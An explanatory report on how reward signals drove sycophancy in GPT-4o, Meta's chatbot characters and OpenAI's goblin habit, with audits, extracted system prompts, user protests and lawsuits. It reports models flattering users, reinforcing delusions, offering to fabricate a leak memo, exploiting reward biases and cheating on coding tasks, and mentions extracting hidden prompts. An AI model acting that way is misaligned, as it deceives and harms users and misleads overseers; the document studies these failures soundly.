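Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta with something close to ChatGPT's memory, another of the changes OpenAI listed. They wrote 3,298 messages, each aimed at a fictional person, and compared the models' replies with and without a paragraph describing that person.

When the profile came directly before the message, it raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in the April update. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation about science and coding came between the profile and the message, the increase over the baseline was 2.42 points.

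This test does not change the models' training, so it captures only the part of the effect that appears while a person is chatting. Williams and colleagues show the part that comes from training, where their model learned to use the profiles to decide whom to flatter. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o on ratings from conversations that included saved memories, the two effects could have reinforced each other. OpenAI has not said whether it did.

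### What carries over to GPT-4o

The experiments best support OpenAI's account of which way user approval pushes a model. A model that already has safety training can learn to encourage bad decisions if training rewards user approval, and this happens in both small and larger open models. Williams and colleagues assumed what their users would approve of, but OpenAI's A/B test supplies some of the missing evidence, since real people preferred the April model to the existing one.

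The size of the effect does not carry over to GPT-4o. Approval was the only reward in the simulated training, whereas GPT-4o's ratings signal was one of several reward signals. The rubric experiment is closer to ordinary post-training, and it moved a small model by about three points, which few users would notice. OpenAI's ratings signal may have been much stronger, or the other changes in the update may have caused more of the sycophancy than most accounts attribute to them.

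The researchers in these studies did not model which users choose to leave a rating. Their simulated users rated every conversation, and the researchers kept only the highest- and lowest-rated ones. ChatGPT users choose when to rate, and those who enjoy being praised may be more likely to do so than those who dislike it and leave. That would push the ratings further towards flattery than a preference study with paid raters would suggest, but this is a guess, and only OpenAI has the data to test it.

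The April failure also looks different from the most worrying simulated one. GPT-4o flattered journalists, developers and people making jokes, which is why complaints spread within a weekend. A model that flattered only 2% of users would have produced few screenshots, and its average scores would have looked normal. If the April update did teach GPT-4o to treat some users worse than others, neither the public reaction nor the tests OpenAI described would have revealed it.

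## Other deployed models changed by a secondary reward

Meta and OpenAI have each described how a secondary reward affected their deployed models. Meta tried to learn from thumbs-up reactions to its chatbot characters, and OpenAI traced its models' tendency to mention goblins to a reward meant for one optional personality. In these cases, both companies could compare several versions of a model, whereas OpenAI based its explanation of the April 2025 sycophancy on a single failed release.

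### Meta's chatbot characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters, which people create, share and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Meta started from its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, opened the product to the public on 29 July 2024, and released eight more versions by April 2025. Its stated goal was engagement. "Breadth" measured how regularly people used the characters during a week-long A/B test, and "depth" measured how much they used them, if they used them at all. Breadth is close to the return rate that helped HH win at OpenAI.

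The main reward came from a preference model. Trained annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, and the model learned to predict their choices. Meta also trained smaller models on what real users did. One estimated the probability that a user would react to a reply with a thumbs-up emoji, and another the probability that the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Each read the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest reply, and training minimised

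−[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)],

where p is the predicted probability and s is 1 if the user did the thing in question and 0 if not. Lambert had inferred that OpenAI built something similar, a reward model that learns from replies rated one at a time.

With this labelling, a user who liked a reply but did nothing counts the same as one who hated it. People who never react add a zero to every reply, so only the people who do react can make the predicted score differ between replies. Meta's thumbs-up model therefore had a selection problem that laboratory studies avoided by having simulated users rate everything.

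In a small study, the thumbs-up and continuation models correlated highly with the preference model and gave similar results when comparing versions. Their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12. Despite this trend, version 12 did badly with real users. Nie and colleagues don't report the size of the study or the correlation. The agreement is also less reassuring because the annotators had ranked replies for engagement, so all three models were predicting much the same thing.

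### Four biases in what users click

Despite the agreement, Nie and colleagues found the user models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because a chatbot could exploit four biases in them.

Two of the biases come from when people click. Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and react to the concrete answer that follows, so a thumbs-up model scores a long answer higher than a clarifying question. They also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The user may be rating the whole conversation, but the model credits the farewell. Nie and colleagues classify these phrases as flattery and write that the bias reproduces the sycophancy problem OpenAI identified in ChatGPT.

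The balance of positive and negative labels varies a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict thumbs-ups by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

The timing biases look more dangerous for reinforcement learning. Meta kept the conversation history fixed and trained only the last reply. Suppose the predicted rating is c(x) + d(x, y), where c depends only on the conversation x and d also depends on the reply y. Under the idealised formula for reinforcement learning used earlier,

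p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp([c(x) + d(x, y)]/b).

The factor exp(c(x)/b) is the same for every reply to a given conversation, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. A model that only recognises romantic role-play is a poor judge of replies, but it does not favour one reply over another unless a reply can itself steer the chat towards romance. A preference for farewells is part of d, so training rewards farewells every time.

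The farewell bias suggests that ratings could lead to sycophancy even if users don't enjoy flattery. Users could be rating useful help, with the credit going to whatever pleasantries came last. But wishing someone good night is very different from congratulating them on stopping their medication, and Meta's paper reports no measurement of sycophancy, which OpenAI had also failed to test for. The paper's main quality metrics include the share of replies with positive sentiment, and Meta treats its rise from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8 as an improvement. None of the listed metrics tracks unwarranted agreement, so they could not show whether Meta's characters were sycophantic.

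### The failure of version 12

Meta released version 12 on 25 November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update. The table gives the A/B results for version 12 and the neighbouring versions, along with the preference model's win rate, which is how often that model rated the new version's reply above the old one's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
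|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

On user traffic, version 12 had the highest win rate, yet people who used it did slightly less with it. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably. They set a ceiling of 65% on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. They write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the ceiling, but their own figures put version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth, at 68.1%. The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for the others in the table, though one failure is very little evidence for setting a threshold.

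The paper never states that version 12 was trained directly on the thumbs-up or continuation models. It attributes the failure to overfitting to user traffic, but elsewhere gives "failure of the V12 experiment" as a reason for keeping user signals out of direct reinforcement learning, which implies that version 12 had used them. Version 12 is therefore good evidence that hard optimisation against a learned reward can backfire with real users, but weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings in particular.

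### Ranking candidate answers instead

Meta kept the thumbs-up and continuation models but reduced their role. For each prompt, a model writes several candidate replies, a reward model scores them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score clears a threshold. The predictions of user behaviour are now additional scores in that ranking.

Picking from a handful of candidates limits how far one round can move the model. Suppose 5% of its replies are flattering and the ranking always picks a flattering reply when there is one. With four candidates, 18.5% of the chosen replies will be flattering, since 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and could take the share close to 100%. But if the next version learned to flatter 18.5% of the time and Meta repeated the selection, the share would reach 56%, and a third round would take it to 96%. Meta rebuilds this dataset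 for every version, so limiting flattery also depends on the main preference model outweighing the user signals.

Changing the reward does not always remove a habit. Meta's researchers hid all emojis from the reward model while it scored replies, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attributed the rise to the model copying and amplifying the style of the conversation histories in its training prompts. OpenAI had a similar problem with mentions of goblins.

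### Why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI described its models' habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, which it had first clearly seen in November 2025. Users reported the phrase "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

The investigation began with complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

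That rise was traced to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an option whose system prompt asked for a "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did ((66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78).

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out: in 76.2% of the datasets examined, it tended to score the outputs with those words higher. Comparing outputs for the same task removes the kind of bias that skewed Meta's models when they recognised a type of conversation. OpenAI does not say how much the scores differed, or whether people or models assigned them. Mother Jones describes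 the scores as rankings by human evaluators.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it could not by itself explain goblins in other responses. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, and inferred that the habit had transferred. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because any other reward that favoured creatures everywhere would produce the same pattern, and OpenAI reported no training run without the Nerdy reward.

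OpenAI also described a second way for the habit to spread. Its models' own outputs can become example answers in later supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many with goblins and gremlins in them, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

Laboratory work suggests that this second route matters. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught small open models to mention goblins under various system prompts. When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. When it was one they call Playful Mentor, which sounds much like Nerdy, the habit spread much less, and the models mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. But teaching the habit first with no system prompt, then again under three special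 prompts, reduced the average gap from 63.5 points to 4.8. Recycled answers could have prepared OpenAI's models in the same way. The goblin experiments trained models only on example answers, so they do not test the direct transfer that OpenAI inferred. In a separate experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning under a single system prompt, and a small model learned to cheat on coding tasks. It cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under one that forbade cheating. Direct transfer is therefore plausible too, although cheating at code is a different habit from a verbal tic.

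OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, dropped the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so these changes came too late for it. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI responded with a written instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction was in files the company had posted on GitHub.

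OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, for anyone who wants to "let the creatures run free". The command has this effect only because the tendency was still in the model. OpenAI's first fix for GPT-4o's flattery was similar, an edit to the system prompt.

### How the two cases compare with April 2025

OpenAI came much closer to isolating the cause of the goblins than of the sycophancy. For the goblins, it identified one reward and showed which outputs it scored higher. For the sycophancy, in May 2025, it listed several changes and wrote that each "may have played a part". OpenAI also had months to investigate the goblins, and mentions of them can be counted automatically. The original complaint about GPT-5.1 was that it was overfamiliar, which is closer to sycophancy, and OpenAI's post doesn't report what it found about that.

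Meta knew which version had failed but did not isolate the reason, although it could have. One of its A/B tests compared two models trained from the same checkpoint on the same data with different reinforcement learning methods, and breadth was 1.52% higher with one of them. The paper reports no such test with and without the user signals. After version 12, Meta changed its annotation guidelines, data and win-rate limits, so the recovery cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

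Only the GPT-4o case shows a reward overcoming a rule that the developer had already written against the behaviour, which is the central feature of the April failure. OpenAI cites no rule that the goblins broke. The Nerdy prompt had asked for playful language, and the ban came afterwards. Nie and colleagues mention safety standards inherited from Llama 3.1 and the instructions that come with each character, but no rule against flattery.

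While Meta was training for engagement, the share of replies that violated a character's written instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Annotators had marked the violations and rewritten replies where necessary, so the training data directly reflected the instructions. Nearly all of the improvement came before the public launch, and the paper does not show whether it would have lasted under strong pressure from users' clicks.

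The cases also differ in how the problem was first noticed. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the April model before its release to users. User complaints led to the search that found the goblins, and employees spotted them in GPT-5.5. At Meta, the first warning was that version 12 lost engagement in its A/B test, whereas the April model had done well in its A/B test. A test that measures engagement can reveal a problem when the behavior a model has learned from its reward puts users off, but not when the model's flattery brings them back.

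Meta's account supports OpenAI's diagnosis better than the many retellings of OpenAI's explanation do, because Meta saw the link between thumbs-ups and pleasantries in its own users' behaviour. It isn't fully independent, since the paper appeared ten months after the rollback and Meta interpreted the link with OpenAI's explanation in mind. Meta's characters are also a different kind of product. People use them for entertainment and company, and a character who adores the user may simply be playing the part its creator wrote.

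## What outsiders found in ChatGPT before and after the rollback

ChatGPT's system prompt, rather than reward signals, could explain the April flattery. The prompt included an instruction to adapt to each user's tone, which OpenAI rewrote late on 27 April 2025, before it began to withdraw the model. If the old wording caused the behaviour, the problem would be a written instruction that the model followed too well, and training would matter much less.

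### The old and new system prompts

OpenAI published neither version of the prompt, but a user known as @elder_plinius, who specialises in getting chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions, had captured both. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets them side by side. *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (CL4R1T4S, 2025), a file in a public collection of extracted prompts, gives the full text.

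| Subject | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Manner | Adapt to the user's tone and preference; "match the user's vibe" | Be warm, direct and professional |
| Honesty and praise | No instruction | Be honest; "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" |
| Curiosity | Show "genuine curiosity" | No instruction |
| Follow-up questions | One at most, "very simple", unless the user asks for more | One at most, "general", unless the user asks for more |
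| Pictures | Search for them, unless the user wants something artistic | The same |

A chatbot can garble its instructions when someone extracts them, but these texts are probably close to the originals. Their closing sentences match almost word for word, and OpenAI later commented on the line about the user's vibe without denying that it was genuine.

The old prompt is a plausible cause. A model that copies the mood of someone announcing a spiritual awakening will sound as if it shares their beliefs. The prompt's instruction also outranked the rule against sycophancy, because the Model Spec placed OpenAI's system messages above user-level defaults.

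The day after the change, Aidan McLaughlin seemed to blame the prompt, writing in the post announcing the first fix that OpenAI had launched "with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison inferred that the line about vibes was the cause. He later corrected this, after OpenAI confirmed that the phrase did not cause the problem and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

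OpenAI changed the model and the prompt at different times, which allows a rough comparison.

| Period in 2025 | Model | System prompt | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | March version | Old, according to observers | Some flattery, which people already mocked |
| 24–27 April | April update | Old | Widespread complaints |
| Late 27 April until the rollback | April update | New | No published measurement |
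| After the rollback | March version | Not stated | "More balanced", according to OpenAI |

If the observers are right, OpenAI changed the model on 24 April without changing the suspect line in the prompt, and the flattery got much worse. The line therefore cannot explain the increase by itself, but it may have contributed, since a model trained to please could take "match the user's vibe" further than its predecessor did. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* also points out that OpenAI's explanation leaves room for other changes to the prompt.

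The repair is weaker evidence that the tendency was in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI wrote that it changed the prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", which describes its aim but doesn't show whether the change worked. It then rolled back the model, which suggests that the new prompt had not solved the problem. But the company was under public pressure, and going back to a known version was the safer choice whatever the new prompt had achieved.

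A partial fix can leave a lot of flattery behind. In the earlier worked example, three changes to training raised the share of flattering answers from 4.7% to 67.9%. A prompt that cut the odds of flattery to a fifth would bring the share down to about 30%. Users would notice such a large improvement, but the share would still be six times the original.

OpenAI has continued to use the system prompt to adjust ChatGPT's manner. On 22 January 2026, it changed the prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, a later default model, to make it more conversational and "better at adapting its tone contextually". This resembles an instruction in the old GPT-4o prompt. OpenAI evidently thought such an instruction was acceptable for a model it had trained differently.

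### ChatGPT's flattery before the April update

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, wrote that people had mocked OpenAI's models as sycophantic "for months" and that the April update made them more so. He had already advised readers to pretend that their work was someone else's, so that the model would have no reason to praise them. The ELEPHANT paper later tested a similar remedy, rewriting prompts in the third person, and reported mixed results across the remedies it tested.

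Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the problem in public when the update came out, before the company decided that the release had gone wrong. According to The Decoder, he called the new version an improvement in intelligence and personality but admitted that it still "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, and promised a fix. This fits his later complaint about "the last couple of" updates.

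The more serious harm also predates April. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and he judges that the update made an existing pattern much worse. He also quotes Connor Leahy, a prominent campaigner on AI risk, who said that after the update he was receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" by email as usual. Leahy called this purely anecdotal, and someone in his position attracts such emails anyway, but his report is more useful than a screenshot because he was comparing the same inbox before and after the update.

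Restoring the March version therefore removed the increase in sycophancy but left whatever sycophancy had been there before. After the rollback, CNN reporter Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It replied that there "could be ways to explore that" in a metaphorical sense, then added that no evidence supports any human being literally a deity. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok answered, "Nah, you're not a god". ChatGPT got the facts right but softened them considerably. This exchange doesn't show how much the rollback changed, though, because there is no answer from the April model for comparison.

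### Tests after the rollback

Outsiders began writing tests within days. On 30 April, the security researcher Joseph Thacker published an evaluation in *Introducing the Glazing Score* (2025) that checks, among other things, whether a model validates obviously irrational beliefs. He worried in particular that a chatbot might tell a potential mass shooter that his cause was just. A test built around such extreme cases would suit the failures that made headlines but would be less sensitive to everyday ones, such as ChatGPT calling a weak outline a game-changer.

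In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, published on 8 May 2025, Steven Adler asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the model people were using by then was fixed. Adler had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether ChatGPT could trick users into accepting insecure code. He thought OpenAI should certainly have had tests for sycophancy, and he described the April model as deceiving users with false flattery, against the company's own goals.

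Adler's doubt about the tests is serious. When Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated approval, the standard sycophancy tests often barely detected the damage. The April update might also have passed a test of whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure.

Outside testers also had trouble reaching the right model. Researchers usually test through the API, which lets a program send prompts to a model without using ChatGPT. Neowin reported that the April update was available only in ChatGPT and not yet to developers, but The Decoder wrote that one API endpoint, "chatgpt-4o-latest", always pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. If Neowin was right, outsiders could test the update only by typing into ChatGPT, and they had about four days to do it. OpenAI shut down the "chatgpt-4o-latest" endpoint on 17 February 2026, and the GPT-4o versions it kept in the API date from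 2024, so nobody outside the company can now test the April model.

### An audit through the chat window

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Princeton University, provides the most detailed later measurement. It compares GPT-4o with GPT-5, which replaced it as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. The team tested the models in October 2025, so its GPT-4o was not the withdrawn update and may differ from the version OpenAI restored in April.

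The team used 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, symptoms of psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience. Kimi K2, an open model from another developer, played the user and continued each conversation for 20 turns. The team ran each opening twice on each model, once through the API and once in ChatGPT, where research assistants copied the messages by hand. This gave 56 conversations and 1,120 replies.

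Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming the conversation, changing the subject to something safer and referring the user to outside help). Each instance got a strength from 1 to 3. The score for a behaviour is

intensity = (sum of the strengths) / (number of turns).

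In ChatGPT, GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was three times GPT-5's. GPT-5 was less sycophantic and pushed back more, but its total for helpful behaviour was only slightly higher. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials. It later praised the result for reading like a real leak and suggested adding a fake company denial.

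GPT-5 still scored nearly 1 for sycophancy. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as almost one sycophantic act per turn, but the score could also come from fewer, stronger instances. Mild flattery in all 20 replies gives a score of 1, and the strongest grade of flattery in only 7 replies gives about the same (21/20 = 1.05), though a user would experience the two very differently. Either way, GPT-5 flattered the simulated user more than it challenged them, five months after OpenAI had promised to deal with the problem.

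GPT-4o's referrals to outside support peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. The totals were similar, so counting referrals alone would not have shown the difference. GPT-5 had the better record, but its responses were sometimes odd. One simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, all while still typing. GPT-5 responded encouragingly and did not question the story.

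GPT-5's average escalation score was 0.28 across only 14 conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between conversations. The standard error is therefore 0.44/√14 ≈ 0.12, and a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.53. Most conversations were probably calm and a few went badly. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours, but switching graders did not change the main results.

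#### Why the route to the model matters

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT. Its harmful score was nearly twice as high through the API, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API. A researcher who used only the API would have found GPT-4o about six times as harmful as GPT-5, or more, but in ChatGPT it was three times as harmful.

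OpenAI adds instructions and safeguards in ChatGPT that API users do not get. The GPT-4o result is what we would expect if those additions were restraining a model otherwise inclined to go along with the user, which is also the most natural reading of the April prompt fix. However, Kirgis and colleagues relied on OpenAI's documentation that the underlying models were identical and could not confirm it.

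Results also changed with the date. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October API tests with August 2025 results on the same 14 openings from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark their method is based on. GPT-5's harmful score was about ten times its helpful score in August, but by October the helpful score was larger by a similar factor. GPT-4o's scores barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in testing is unlikely to explain the shift. OpenAI had probably changed GPT-5, or something around it, without changing the name.

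Kirgis and colleagues conclude that companies' policy choices influence these behaviours. That is plausible, because OpenAI had penalised sycophancy in GPT-5's training, but GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. The audit also excludes memory, because the assistants used temporary chats. OpenAI had said that memory can make sycophancy worse, so long-standing users may have seen worse behaviour than the audit found.

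### Company figures and independent ones

OpenAI's statements about its own progress deserve some skepticism. The company used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so it should expect good results on any test that resembles the score, and those results are weaker evidence about conversations unlike the ones used in training. A competitor's tests may be biased in the opposite direction. Anthropic tested several OpenAI models and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worse on many measures, such as cooperating with misuse. But a version of Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the judging, and the tests used 250 opening prompts that Anthropic called "fairly arbitrary".

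Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in Claude. In May 2026, Willison quoted its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was in proportion to merit. These figures are not comparable with the audit's, but they show that an average can hide much higher rates on particular subjects. Claude did worst on spirituality, and several of the worst reports about GPT-4o came from people who believed they were having a spiritual awakening.

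Human judgement gives a more independent benchmark. Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* reports on a preprint that used 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Chatbots sided with the poster in 42% of the cases where human readers had judged the poster's behaviour inappropriate. The readers saw the same accounts as the chatbots, so the gap can't be explained by the fact that people usually tell such stories in their own favour. The figure covers several chatbots and is not a score for GPT-4o.

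A chatbot that sides with its user in a quarrel puts the other person at a disadvantage. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) tests sycophancy with a bet, in which a verdict that pleases the user makes another person lose. Ben Natan and Tsur designed the test partly to avoid the loaded wording of earlier tests, which can push a model towards agreement and so exaggerate how much it normally agrees.

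Fortune (2026) reported on a study of sycophantic advice that varied the tone of replies while keeping the content the same. According to a co-author, Cinoo Lee, tone had no bearing on the results. For OpenAI's April prompt, this suggests that telling the model to be "direct" would matter less than telling it to avoid ungrounded praise, since a model can endorse a bad decision in a businesslike tone.

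### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for almost everyone. Many users objected, calling the new model "flat" and "lobotomized", and one compared it to an "overworked secretary". OpenAI soon let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again. Altman wrote that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". On 13 August he said OpenAI was working to make GPT-5 feel warmer.

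So within four months OpenAI faced public anger over a model that was too agreeable and then over one that was too cold. The second protest doesn't prove that people want flattery, though it is often taken that way. Some users objected to losing a model without warning, or to GPT-5's automatic choice between models, which gave them less control. OpenAI later wrote that users who had asked for GPT-4o back valued its help with creative ideas, its conversational style and its warmth. A person can want all of these without wanting praise for a bad plan, and the study in Fortune suggests that tone and harmful agreement can be separated.

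The people who protested were also a self-selected group, and they were not asking for the withdrawn update back. OpenAI's A/B test is better evidence that users liked the April version, because people in the test preferred it without having campaigned for anything. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* also observed at the time of the rollback that "lots of users seemed to like the sycophancy".

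On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that most users had moved to GPT-5.2. This is poor evidence of what people preferred, since GPT-4o was by then an option for subscribers and most people use a product's default model. The retirement, the day before Valentine's Day, caused another protest, under the slogan #Keep4o. One user begged OpenAI not to kill "the only model that still feels human". Some users regarded their relationships with it as romantic.

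Users' attachment to GPT-4o made its sycophancy harder for OpenAI to correct than an ordinary fault. The users who depended on the model most had the strongest reason to object when OpenAI replaced it, and they were also among those a flattering model could harm most.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

At least nine US lawsuits allege that GPT-4o encouraged teenagers to end their lives. Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI in a California court in 2025, also attack the company's later safeguards. Kirgis and colleagues cite the Raines' complaint for the claim that the GPT-5 system card revealed badly inadequate testing for this kind of behaviour. These are allegations by one side.

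The April update can account for very few of the alleged harms. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for about 21 months, from May 2024 to February 2026, apart from a brief absence in August 2025. The withdrawn version was fully live for about four days, or 0.6% of that time. Harmful conversations like those in press reports also tend to develop over long periods, and Kirgis and colleagues note that many users talk to ChatGPT for far longer than the 20 turns they tested.

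Message dates could show which version a person was talking to, at least for people who kept their conversations. Most of the dates probably fall outside those four days, in which case the lawsuits will mainly concern the GPT-4o that OpenAI considered normal, including the version it restored on 29 April.
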